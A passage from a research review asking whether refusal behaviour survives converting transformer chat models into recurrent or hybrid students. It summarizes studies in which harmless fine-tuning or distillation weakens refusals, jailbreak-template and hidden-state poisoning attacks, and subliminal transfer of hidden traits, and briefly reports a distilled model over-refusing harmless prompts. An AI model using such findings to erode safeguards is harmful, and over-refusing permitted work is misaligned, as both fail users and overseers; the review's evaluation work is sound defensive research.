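Bosco and Srinivasan's comparison doesn't show how much of a teacher's refusal behavior a student keeps. The models they compared came from different developers, who used different data and probably put different amounts of effort into safety. In the jailbreak results without the defense, the two transformers, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, differ more from each other than Mistral does from any of the recurrent models. When models of the same design differ this much, comparing unrelated models can't isolate the effect of the architecture, let alone the effect of changing it after training.

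*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. It describes a hybrid counterpart to the Olmo 3 transformers, with post-training based on the data used for Olmo 3. The hybrid did better than Olmo 3 on knowledge tasks after both pretraining and post-training, but after post-training it trailed on long reasoning problems. The developers expect that adapting the data to the hybrid would help. They also found that early results were sensitive to the software used to generate text, and describe post-training for hybrids as being "in its infancy".

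So the same post-training can have different results in a hybrid and a transformer, even when the hybrid starts out stronger. Whether this extends to refusals is unknown, because the developers say they have not considered how switching to a hybrid affects safety. They suggest safety evaluations as future work. The comparison would be worth making because the Olmo 3 recipe includes examples of refusals that both models could have learned from.

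Even that would only show whether a hybrid learns to refuse as well as a transformer does, not whether refusals survive conversion. Hauzenberger and colleagues converted an Olmo 3 model, which could have allowed a comparison of all three cases, but they used the 7B base model, which had no post-trained behavior to preserve.

Recurrent layers might also introduce new safety problems. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) reports that recurrent state has a weakness to adversarial text that attention lacks. If converted models share this weakness, a student could copy its teacher's refusals perfectly and still be easier to attack than the teacher. A test that used only harmful requests without adversarial text would miss the difference.

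The difference doesn't always favor attention, though. Bosco and Srinivasan's probe for harmful prompts kept working on Falcon-Mamba against an attacker who adapted to it, while the probe on a transformer became less effective under the same kind of attack. We therefore shouldn't assume that a student is less safe just because it is recurrent.

### Possible reasons for the gap

None of these papers explains why refusals were left out, so the reasons suggested here are inferences. The most obvious is that people convert models to save memory and time, so they look for damage where a fixed-size state is most likely to cause it, such as in retrieval from long texts. Raje and colleagues criticize earlier work for relying on tests that only compare probabilities. They argue for testing long-context retrieval and multi-step reasoning because those are the uses that justify conversion. The criticism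 is a good one, but the harder tests they propose still measure ability rather than refusal.

Habit probably also helps explain the lack of refusal tests. Goldstein and colleagues compare eight conversion methods and list a model for each. Four of those models were converted from base models, so a refusal test would have had little to measure in them. Papers that converted chat models then used many of the same benchmarks, since that was the only way to compare their converted models with earlier ones. The first team to publish a refusal rate would have no earlier result to compare it with.

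Recovery rates and relative scores, the usual ways of summarizing results, don't suit refusals either. They rely on higher numbers being better, but a refusal rate can also rise because the model refuses more harmless requests.

Readers may miss the gap because of the word "alignment". Wang and colleagues use it, as is common, for preference training in general, and they compare "alignment methods" by their MT-Bench scores. They do not claim to have tested safety, but someone who searched the paper for alignment results would find a table of chat scores and could easily mistake it for evidence that the student is as safe as its teacher.

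Model size is a weaker explanation. Most of these students have eight billion parameters or fewer, so their developers may have seen them as research prototypes that could do little harm. But Goldstein and colleagues released students with 32 and 72 billion parameters for anyone to download.

Cost is an even weaker explanation for the lack of refusal tests. Hauzenberger and colleagues already used GPT-5.1 to grade their student models' chat answers, and could have used it to grade refusals too. Bosco and Srinivasan used only 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per condition, and an openly available model judged the answers. Two human raters agreed with that judge 94.8% of the time.

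The most likely explanation may be that different people study conversion and refusal. Researchers who convert models want to know what the new layers can do, and researchers who study refusal tend to pick well-known models trained in the usual way. Bosco and Srinivasan's seven models include Qwen2.5-7B. Goldstein and colleagues had already converted its instruction-tuned version into QRWKV7 and published the weights, so adding the converted model could have produced the first direct comparison.

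## What do studies of distillation, fine-tuning and compression predict?

Without direct measurements, the next best evidence comes from three operations that conversion resembles. Conversion is partly distillation, because the student learns from a teacher, and partly fine-tuning, because the weights of a finished chat model keep changing as it trains on new text. It is also a kind of compression, because a layer that needs less computation approximates one that needs more. Researchers have often measured refusals after distillation and fine-tuning, though in ordinary transformers that kept their attention layers. Their results suggest that even harmless training text can badly weaken refusals, and that learning from a teacher protects refusals mainly when the training prompts include harmful ones.

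### Distillation on harmless instructions

The closest parallel to conversion comes from Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took three small chat models that already refused harmful requests and trained each to imitate a larger chat model from the same family. The training text was Dolly-15K, the general instruction set that also supplied some of Raje's prompts. The loss gave equal weight to cross-entropy on the dataset's answers and KL divergence from the teacher. The teachers were also safety-trained, so nothing in the setup obviously favored harmful answers.

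The students still became less safe on most tests. The table shows their attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests. They were trained on the same examples in two formats, either as plain text or with the markers of each model's chat template around them.

| Student | Test | Before | After plain text | After chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
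| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

Chat format was worse in every row. It also changed the students' internal refusal directions more. Their cosine similarity with the original direction (1 means no change) was 0.53 to 0.75 after training on chat format, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 after training on plain text. Budathoki and colleagues suspect that training on many helpful answers that follow the chat markers weakens the link between those markers and refusing.

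This complicates the choice of conversion data. Harmless chat data trains the student only toward helping at the chat markers, where the signal of harm is easiest to read. The location of that signal had seemed to favor converting on chat data. Web text doesn't train the student at the markers, which is an advantage if the student still refuses, as these students did at the start, but a disadvantage if the new recurrent layers have to relearn what happens there.

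The refusal direction is also an unreliable sign of safety. Llama's direction hardly moved after plain-text training (0.97), yet the success rate of HarmBench attacks on the model more than doubled.

Training students to match a teacher did little to keep them safe. Gemma students trained in chat format on the dataset's answers alone reached 53.2% on SORRY-Bench, compared with 51.4% for those that also matched a teacher. On HarmBench, the Llama student reached 22.5% without a teacher and 39.8% with one. A safe teacher may give much the same probabilities as an unsafe one on a recipe request, so a student that matches it there won't necessarily learn to refuse.

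The teacher was a separate, larger model, so the student had to move away from its old behavior to match it. This is an important difference from most conversions, in which the teacher is the student's own original model and a perfect match would restore every refusal.

### Copying another model's refusals

Adding refusals to the training text can make a model easier to jailbreak. Zhang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on the answers that OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages, then tested the models on 3,150 others (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, 2026). The attack success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. It also rose from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B, but that could be chance. More clearly, Llama gave fewer safe answers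 and more that the judge classed as invalid.

The teacher failed on only 3.1% of the test prompts, so its own mistakes explain little of the damage. Zhang and colleagues attribute more of it to the kind of answer the teacher gave. About a third of its responses discussed a sensitive subject at length but stopped short of anything harmful, rather than simply declining. A small student can learn to discuss such subjects without learning where to stop. When the researchers removed these "boundary" answers, the damage shrank or reversed, though the models still got worse at math.

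I expect this problem to be smaller in conversion, because the student starts with the teacher's judgment and trains on its probabilities at every token.

The result is a more direct reason for caution about repairing a converted student with refusals taken from another model. A richer training signal is also not always safer. Zhang and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which matching a teacher's probabilities harmed safety more than copying its answers did.

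Deliberative alignment is a more elaborate way to teach a student model to refuse. The teacher, a reasoning model, reads safety policies, reasons about a prompt and answers it. The student then trains on the reasoning and the answer without seeing the policies. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested this with seven teachers and six students in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. A safety gap remained between teacher and student, and a larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student.

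They also found that when a student gave an unsafe answer, its probabilities were closer to those of the model it had started from than when it gave a safe one. So they had the student write eight answers and kept the one whose internal representation least resembled the starting model's. This reduced attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests.

If students fall back on the model they started from, most conversions will probably keep refusing, because they start from a chat model that refuses. The finding also applies to conversions that take their weights from one model and use another as the teacher, as Wang and colleagues did with a 70B teacher. When the two models would respond differently to a request, the student may well respond like the one that supplied its weights.

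Distillation can push a student toward too much caution as well. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* reports on a model distilled from a reasoning teacher.

This 2026 paper found that the distilled model refused 32% of the harmless prompts on a test of moral judgment, compared with 0.5% for an ordinary chat model.

### Whose text the student learns from

Off-policy distillation trains the student on text from the teacher or a dataset. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token, as in the last stage of Raje's recipe. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two as ways of passing on safety.

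Their main teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, a small model whose pretraining text included refusal dialogues and safety-minded rewrites of harmful web pages. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, which has the same architecture but ordinary pretraining. After distillation on safety prompts, they fine-tuned every model on GSM8K math problems to see whether the refusals would last. The figures are average attack success rates on four tests.

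| Model | Before math training | After math training |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM itself, with safety post-training | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Student of SafeLM, on-policy | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| Student of SafeLM, off-policy | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Student of an ordinary safety-trained model, on-policy | 1.78% | 15.82% |
| Safety post-training without distillation | 2.58% | 14.16% |

Before the math training, the on-policy and off-policy students of SafeLM were practically indistinguishable. Afterward, the off-policy student gave harmful answers three times as often as the on-policy student. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the text each student saw. A student that begins a harmful answer produces text that a safe teacher would hardly ever write, so only on-policy training covers it. That training made harmful words much less likely at those points.

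In the fourth row, on-policy distillation from an ordinary safety-trained teacher produced refusals no more durable than those from standard post-training, which limits how much it can help in conversion. Most teachers in conversion are ordinary chat models, so Raje's method might copy their refusals faithfully and still produce a student that loses them in the next round of fine-tuning, as the teacher would. Raje's prompts also did not concern safety, unlike those used for the fourth-row result.

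In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026), Guo, Ma and colleagues describe a repair method that is more encouraging for conversion. They started with chat models that fine-tuning had made willing to answer harmful requests. They then trained each model to match its original, safe version on harmful prompts and its fine-tuned version on ordinary tasks. This restored most of the lost refusals and preserved the task skills. The repair worked less well when its prompt format differed from the one used in the harmful training. Developers who convert a model always have the original, so they can use this method by adding harmful prompts to the training data.

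### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Even if a recipe includes no harmful prompts, refusals might still pass to the student through unrelated text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed a similar effect, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for a certain animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student with the same starting weights, trained on those numbers, then tended to name that animal as its favorite.

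Shared weights offer an explanation. Suppose the student's weights differ from the teacher's by a small vector $\delta$. On a text $x$, their outputs then differ by about $J(x)\,\delta$, where the matrix $J(x)$ holds the sensitivity of the output to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, changes $\delta$ by $-\eta J^\top J\delta$. The overlap between this step and $\delta$ is

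$$\delta^\top(-\eta J^\top J\,\delta) = -\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \le 0,$$

so a small step never takes the student further from the teacher, whatever the text is about.

A converted student meets this condition only in part. Its MLPs, embeddings and output layer start as copies, but its recurrent layers have no counterpart in the teacher and add an error of their own, $r(x)$. If $\delta$ now stands for the difference in the copied weights alone, the overlap becomes

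$$-\eta\big(\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 + (J\delta)^\top r\big),$$

and the second term can have either sign. When conversion begins, $\delta$ is zero and the step is $-\eta J^\top r$. It moves the copied weights away from the teacher's, to make up for the errors of the new layers. The pull back toward the teacher becomes reliable only once those errors are small. This is another reason to keep the MLPs frozen until the recurrent layers work.

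Sharing weights may matter less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, taught animal preferences to small Pythia models and passed them on to student models through numbers. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, typically by 35 percentage points. When starting weights and data order both differed, 19% did, typically by less than one point. But when students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities on text the students had written, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Conversion also trains on probabilities, so its new layers would not necessarily prevent this kind of transfer.

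Other results are less favorable. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer through numbers between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect depends on the prompt. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, one Qwen model answered "wolf" 50% of the time under the system prompt used in training but only 13% of the time without it, compared with 9% before training. Converting a student on web pages and then using it as a chatbot changes the context more than removing a system prompt does.

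Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of only a small added set called a LoRA adapter. Conversion usually trains all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters.

A favorite animal is also much simpler than refusal, which depends on what the user asks. *Beyond Owls* (2026) gives some evidence that conditional behavior can also transfer from teacher to student. Its teacher had a hidden rule linking names to French, and a student trained on numbers the teacher generated partly learned the rule. But in all of the paper's experiments, the students showed the tested behavior less strongly than their teachers.

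Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, studied refusal itself. They weakened a teacher's refusals to various degrees, had it answer harmless prompts, and trained a copy of the original model on the answers. The transfer ratio is the rise in the student's attack success rate divided by the rise in the teacher's:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{student}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{control student}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{weakened teacher}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{original teacher}}}.$$

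With the most heavily weakened teachers, the ratio was 0.32 for Llama-2 and 0.61 for Qwen2.5. Moderate weakening hardly transferred to the Llama-2 student.

So training on harmless text can transfer part of a change in refusal, but not all of it. The experiment did not test the direction that conversion needs, from a teacher that refuses to a student that may have stopped. If a similar fraction transferred in that direction, a student that lost half its refusals when its layers changed would recover some of them from harmless text but still refuse much less often than its teacher.

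Konig's control students trained on the unaltered teacher's harmless answers, and their attack success rates were 2% and 6%, compared with 1% and 4% for the teachers. Budathoki's students also trained on harmless instructions but lost much more of their safety behavior. The most likely reason is that Konig's control students had little to change, because they learned from text that their own starting model had produced, while Budathoki's students learned from Dolly answers written by people.

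### A hundred harmless examples

Fine-tuning studies show what can happen when there is no teacher. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could remove a chat model's refusals, and that harmless instruction data could weaken them too. The second finding has held up well, and Guo, Chen and colleagues report an extreme case in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). Fine-tuning on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Qwen model's MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. Extra safety training on 10,000 examples beforehand brought the Llama model's attack success rate to zero, but fine-tuning on the same 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 59.6%.

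That damage took 25 updates, with 20 examples per update and five passes through the data. Goldstein's students go through about 10,000 updates, but these train them to match the teacher's probabilities, which limits how far their behavior moves and makes the updates less of a concern than their number suggests. Wang's fine-tuning on instruction datasets has no teacher, and it uses far more than 100 examples.

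The learning rate also matters. Guo and colleagues used a rate of 0.00005, which is five times the rate for Hauzenberger's Llama student and about 70 times the rate for the Qwen student. Other ways of limiting how much the model changes helped at first. With LoRA, for example, the Llama model's attack success rate was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000.

Most of the damage was in the last MLPs. The signal favoring refusal still grew from layer to layer, but a stronger signal favoring compliance overtook it. When the researchers replaced the last layer's output at the start of the answer with the output from before fine-tuning, they recovered 97% of the original margin in favor of refusing. The ability to recognize harmful requests had evidently survived, so ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate down to zero.

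Guo and colleagues explain the fragility by how sharply refusals respond to changes in the weights. For a harmful prompt, let $g$ be the gradient of the log probability of a refusal. Averaging $g g^\top$ over prompts gives a matrix $F$, and a small change $\delta$ in the weights then shifts that log probability by a mean squared amount of

$$\overline{(g^\top\delta)^2} = \delta^\top F\,\delta.$$

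The largest eigenvalue of $F$ measures the effect of a change in the worst direction. In the output matrix of the last MLP, fine-tuning multiplied this eigenvalue by 11.2 for refusals but only by 1.2 for science questions. The shift grows with the square root of the eigenvalue, so a further change of the same size could move refusals about 3.3 times as far as before fine-tuning. Later stages of a multi-stage training recipe could therefore do more harm than earlier ones.

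The location of the damage is a concern for conversion because all the main recipes later train the inherited MLPs. A converted student could therefore fail in two places. Its recurrent layers might not pass on the signal that a request is harmful, and its last MLPs might not act on that signal. Ten safety examples could fix the fault in the MLPs, but probably not the one in the recurrent layers.

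DPO, the last step in Wang's recipe, can also erode refusals. The two copies of Pythia in *Similar Models Learn Differently* refused about equally often before DPO, but the one trained on web text then lost more of its refusals. The difference was just 2.3 percentage points, but no test of the models before DPO had predicted it.

The loss of safety is hard to predict for any particular model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that changing only the random seed could shift safety scores substantially. Fine-tuning also does not always reduce safety. Among medical models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

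### Rounding and pruning

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning sets some weights to zero. Like conversion, both aim to reduce the memory or compute a model needs without changing what it does, and developers usually judge them by whether accuracy stays about the same. Equal accuracy is weak evidence of equal behavior. Two models that each answer 70% of questions correctly can give different answers to as many as 60% of them, and neither figure measures refusals.

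The matrix $F$ suggests that rounding should disturb refusals less than training does. Unlike the changes from pruning, rounding errors point in more or less random directions. If a change of length $\varepsilon$ spreads evenly over $d$ directions, the mean squared shift is $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)/d$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues. A change of the same length in the worst direction gives $\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$. For refusals, a few eigenvalues make up most of the sum and $d$ is in the millions, so random errors mostly miss the directions that affect refusals most. However, rounding errors can be much larger in total than the changes from a short fine-tuning run, so this doesn't settle which does more harm.

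In one reassuring result, Konig's control students remained nearly as safe as their teachers even though they were trained on top of weights rounded to four bits. Shang and colleagues leave the effects of quantization and pruning on safety acquired by distillation to future work.

Of the three, compression is the least similar to recurrent conversion, because a quantized or pruned attention layer still compares the current token with every earlier one. A recurrent layer makes errors that depend on the text and tend to grow with its length. These errors may well be largest in situations that the training text didn't cover.

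### What to expect from each recipe

Hauzenberger's student models look most at risk. All their weights were trained on chat data that included no dataset meant to teach refusals, and nine-tenths of the loss was for matching the text. The Qwen student should have been better protected than the Llama student because its learning rate was very low, though averaging the experts may have protected both.

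Wang's first stage should do little harm to instruction-following and safety behaviors, since the student learns from the teacher's answers, much as Konig's control students did. The later fine-tuning and DPO are riskier. Goldstein's recipe avoids both risks by training on plain text and using a teacher for almost all of the training, but its recurrent layers are never trained on chat prompts. Raje's recipe is the most likely to preserve these behaviors, because the student learns from the model it was converted from, on answers the student itself generates.

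These forecasts all come from experiments on models that could already refuse, so training could only weaken their refusals or leave them unchanged. A student whose attention layers have just been replaced can't write an accurate sentence or refuse reliably, so training must first restore those abilities. The fine-tuning results may therefore overstate how much refusal is lost in conversion, because those experiments had no teacher to restore it. They may also understate the loss, because the fine-tuned models had attention layers that could still detect harmful requests.

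If later training is the main cause of lost refusals, a purely recurrent student and a hybrid trained on the same data should lose similar numbers of them, and training on a few safety examples should restore them in both. If the recurrent layers are the main cause, the purely recurrent student should lose more refusals, and the same examples should help it less.

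## How could one test whether safety behavior survived?

The simplest test would be to give a teacher and its student the same harmful requests and count how many each refuses. This would show whether the student refuses less, but not why. Testing whether the new layers or the new training text caused a drop in refusals would also require a copy of the teacher that keeps its attention layers and gets the same training as the student.

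### Which models to compare

Teacher and student should receive the same tokens, including the chat template and any system prompt, and generate answers with the same settings. Hauzenberger and colleagues used the same worked examples, context lengths and limits on answer length for both models in their benchmarks. A refusal test should also use the same judge and scoring rules for both, because scoring alone can change a result. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), a model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when only the filter that extracts answers from its output was changed.

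The software that runs the models can also affect the results. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct repeatedly, sometimes on different hardware or software, and 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers changed between right and wrong. A compressed 70B model scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original, but the drop was much smaller in another program, so most of it seems to have come from a bug. Recurrent layers run on newer code than attention does, so an apparent loss of refusals could also come from a bug. Running the teacher twice would measure the noise, and running the student in two programs would help rule out a bug.

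The copy of the teacher that keeps its attention is the control. It should train on the same text as the student, with the same loss, learning rate and number of updates. If $R_T$, $R_C$ and $R_S$ are the refusal rates of the teacher, the control and the student, then

$$R_T - R_S = (R_T - R_C) + (R_C - R_S).$$

The first difference on the right is the effect of the training, and the second is the effect of replacing attention. If the teacher refused 98% of harmful requests, the control 96.5% and the student 96%, the training would account for 1.5 of the 2 percentage points lost, and replacing attention for the other 0.5.

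In Hauzenberger and colleagues' retrieval tests, the unconverted transformer also got worse after further training. The students had not trained on long texts, so the researchers could not tell how much of the students' decline was due to the fixed-size state.

The control is more useful for some recipes than for others. In the main stage of Goldstein and colleagues' recipe, the only target is the teacher's probabilities. The control would match these perfectly from the start, so any drop in refusals at that stage must come from the new layers or from the way the other weights adapt to them. The control would be much more useful for Hauzenberger's recipe, in which nine-tenths of the training loss is for predicting the text. It would also be useful for the fine-tuning and DPO at the end of Wang and colleagues' recipe.

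The experiment should also vary how many attention layers the student keeps. Wang and colleagues' series of a half, a quarter, an eighth and none would work, with every student trained the same way. Losses caused by the recurrent layers should grow as attention layers are removed, while losses caused by the training should be about the same in every student and in the control. A sudden drop between two students would suggest that a particular attention layer mattered. Comparing two students that keep the same number of attention layers in different places would test this.

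Each conversion should be repeated with several random seeds, because a single conversion at each level of attention could easily produce a trend by chance. Singh compared two methods of compressing models to four bits, each tuned on a small sample of text. Drawing a different sample reversed which method looked better in five of eight comparisons.

### What to ask them

The plain harmful requests should range from blatant to borderline. Each should be paired with a similar but harmless request, like the questions about blowing up a house and blowing up a balloon, so that the test also measures over-refusal.

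An adversarial prompt developed on the teacher may work less well on the student only because it was fitted to a different model. A fair test would use a fixed set of jailbreaks on both models, then let an automated attacker adapt to each with the same number of attempts. The results should list each jailbreak's success rate separately. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tried 18 jailbreak templates on each harmful request, with many sampled answers per template. For three of the four models tested, at least one template eventually worked on every request. If the teacher already fails on every request by this measure, the measure can't show whether the student is worse.

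The fourth test is whether the student still follows a system prompt after many turns. A developer might tell a model at the start of a conversation never to give medication doses, and a user might ask for one an hour later. An attention layer can still access the rule, but in Hauzenberger's student models, the recurrent state has to store most of it once the conversation exceeds the 512-token attention window. The Qwen student retrieved a fact hidden in a 4,096-token text only 14% of the time.

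Transformers also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on, so the test should measure the teacher's decline as a baseline. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in conversations where the user's constraints could change. The model followed 88.7% of the active constraints in its first answer and 65.3% in its eighth. If a student fell from 80% to 45% over the same turns, its 35-point drop would be only about 12 points larger than the teacher's.

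The choice of rules also affects the result. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) gave models formatting instructions along with another task, such as a math problem. Compliance fell most for instructions about how to end an answer, by as much as 50 percentage points, but stayed at or near 100% for bans on commas or particular words. Many safety rules are bans, so they may be fairly durable. But a test should include rules that require an action, such as ending every medical answer with advice to see a doctor, or it could miss most of the forgetting.

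If the student breaks a rule, it may have forgotten the rule, or it may remember the rule and fail to apply it. Even models with full attention fail in the second way. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), GPT-4o reproduced earlier instructions word for word in 61% of cases and came close in most others, yet often failed to follow them. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) likewise reports that a model can pass a memory check and still break a standing rule later in the conversation. The test could therefore end with two copies of each conversation, one in which the user asks for something the rule forbids and another in which the user asks what the rule was. Using separate copies keeps the question about the rule from reminding the model of it before the forbidden request.

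A useful test would include both scripted conversations, in which every model sees the same history, and conversations in which each model writes its own replies. The scripted conversations test memory over a known distance, while the others also include the drift that Raje and colleagues observed. Varying the distance from a few hundred to 16,000 tokens would show whether models obey a rule less once it leaves the attention window.

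### Refusals, mistakes and confusion

A model can have a low attack success rate even if it rarely refuses. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), a GPT-6-Luna model given direct harmful requests produced harmful answers 2.7% of the time and explicit refusals 46.0% of the time. Inside DrugAgent, a drug research system, it produced harmful answers 1.3% of the time but explicit refusals only 8.7% of the time. Most of its answers there were neither, at least by a keyword count.

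A converted student may be harmless only because it is confused, and a study of language models working in several languages offers a close parallel. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models harmful requests along with web pages that would help answer them. They then audited 200 harmless answers from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that had been told to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model had blamed the language or failed to produce a usable answer. An automated judge sorted the answers without human checks, and some categories were debatable. The 51.5% falls to 34.5% if vague answers with no usable instructions don't count as failures.

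The same models also received harmful requests translated into four languages with less text on the web, such as Igbo and Lao. Harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in these languages, while failures rose from 8.2% to 22.0% and refusals stayed at about 25%. A poor conversion could produce the same pattern, making the student look safer than its teacher without refusing more often. Further training that made the student more capable might then also make it more harmful.

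A judge can often tell safe behavior from harmless misunderstanding by answering two questions about each response: whether it is safe, and whether the model understood the request. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* and called harmless misunderstandings "safe by accident". Of the eight models they tested, GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, at 1.1%, but another 9.9% of its answers were safe only by accident. They also compared their judge, GPT-5.5, with human labels on 250 answers. Agreement was 0.94 for understanding and 0.79 for safety (1 is perfect), so understanding seems easier to judge automatically.

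A second check is to ask the student what each harmful request is trying to achieve. Nawal and colleagues did this separately from the main test. The four smaller models correctly summarized 99.2% of the English requests, but between 10.0% and 48.4% of those in languages with less web text. For a converted student, the most informative refusal rate would cover only the requests it can summarize, reported alongside the overall rate.

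The student should write this summary in its own words rather than pick it from a list. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) converted a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found that it chose answer A on 81% of multiple-choice questions. On 106 of 161 questions, it kept the same letter when the options changed places. A student with this fault would fail a multiple-choice comprehension test whether or not it understood the request.

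### Harmful answers beneath a refusal

Many evaluations use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so can hide a loss of safety behavior. If the probability of opening with "Sorry" fell from 0.9 in the teacher to 0.6 in the student, both models would still open with "Sorry" every time, and the test would show no difference.

Kapoor and colleagues propose measuring the probability of a harmful answer directly. For a prompt $x$ and continuations $y$ of $L$ tokens, this probability is

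$$H_L(x) = \sum_{y\ \text{harmful}} p(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can compute this sum exactly, because each step has tens of thousands of possible tokens. Kapoor and colleagues therefore build a tree of likely continuations. At each step they keep the most probable next tokens until these cover 99% of the probability, up to a maximum of two. After eight tokens the tree has at most $2^8 = 256$ branches. A language model classifies each branch as harmful or not, and the estimate is the sum of the harmful branches' probabilities.

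They tested four chat models on 100 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, none gave a harmful answer. But the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. If these estimates were exact for a particular request, a user who asked ten times with ordinary random sampling would have about a 4% chance of getting a harmful answer from either Qwen2.5 model and a 91% chance from Mistral-7B.

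The estimates are rough. The tree leaves out every branch beyond the top two, so it can miss harmful answers, and eight tokens usually show only how an answer begins. The result also depends on the judge. Still, the estimates have some predictive value. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full answers for each of 540 combinations of request and jailbreak and scored them with a different judge. The rank correlation between the estimate and the share of harmful answers was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model.

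This method suits converted models well because conversion may weaken many refusals before it reverses any. A rise in harmful probability from 0.004 to 0.2 would be a serious loss, even if the student still refused every request under greedy decoding. The measure also needs the check on understanding, because a damaged student that puts much of its probability on nonsense will have a low harmful probability for the wrong reason.

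### Counting lost refusals

Suppose the experiment uses 1,000 harmful prompts. The teacher refuses 980 and the student refuses 960. Because both models received the same prompts, their answers can be compared one by one:

| | Student refuses | Student does not refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teacher refuses** | 945 | 35 | 980 |
| **Teacher does not refuse** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Total** | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

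The student lost 35 refusals and gained 15. The other 950 prompts say nothing about which model refuses more often. If conversion had no effect on the overall refusal rate, each of the 50 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With $b$ refusals lost and $c$ gained, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(35-15)^2}{50} = 8.0,$$

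which gives a p-value of about 0.005. A split this uneven would be rare by chance. The estimated drop is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 3.4.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) used the same test to compare models with and without access to tools. On one set of prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 228 refusals when it had tools and gained 96. The gains matter because some answers would change even if the same model were rerun, 13 to 28 per 1,000 prompts at the noise levels Kübler and colleagues measured. Those changes should go in both directions about equally, so an imbalance between losses and gains suggests a real effect.

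Comparing two models' answers prompt by prompt usually requires far fewer prompts than treating their results as independent. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many. The reduction is greatest when both models fail on the same prompts. In the example, the two models share only five failures, so an unpaired test would do nearly as well, with a p-value of about 0.009.

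Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times on a large knowledge test with some randomness in its answers. Removing the questions whose results never changed cut the test nearly in half but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 changes that appeared when they compressed the model to four bits. A refusal test could similarly use fewer blatantly harmful requests and more borderline ones. It should still keep some of the blatant ones, because conversion can damage a model in ways that random variation in the teacher's answers would not predict.

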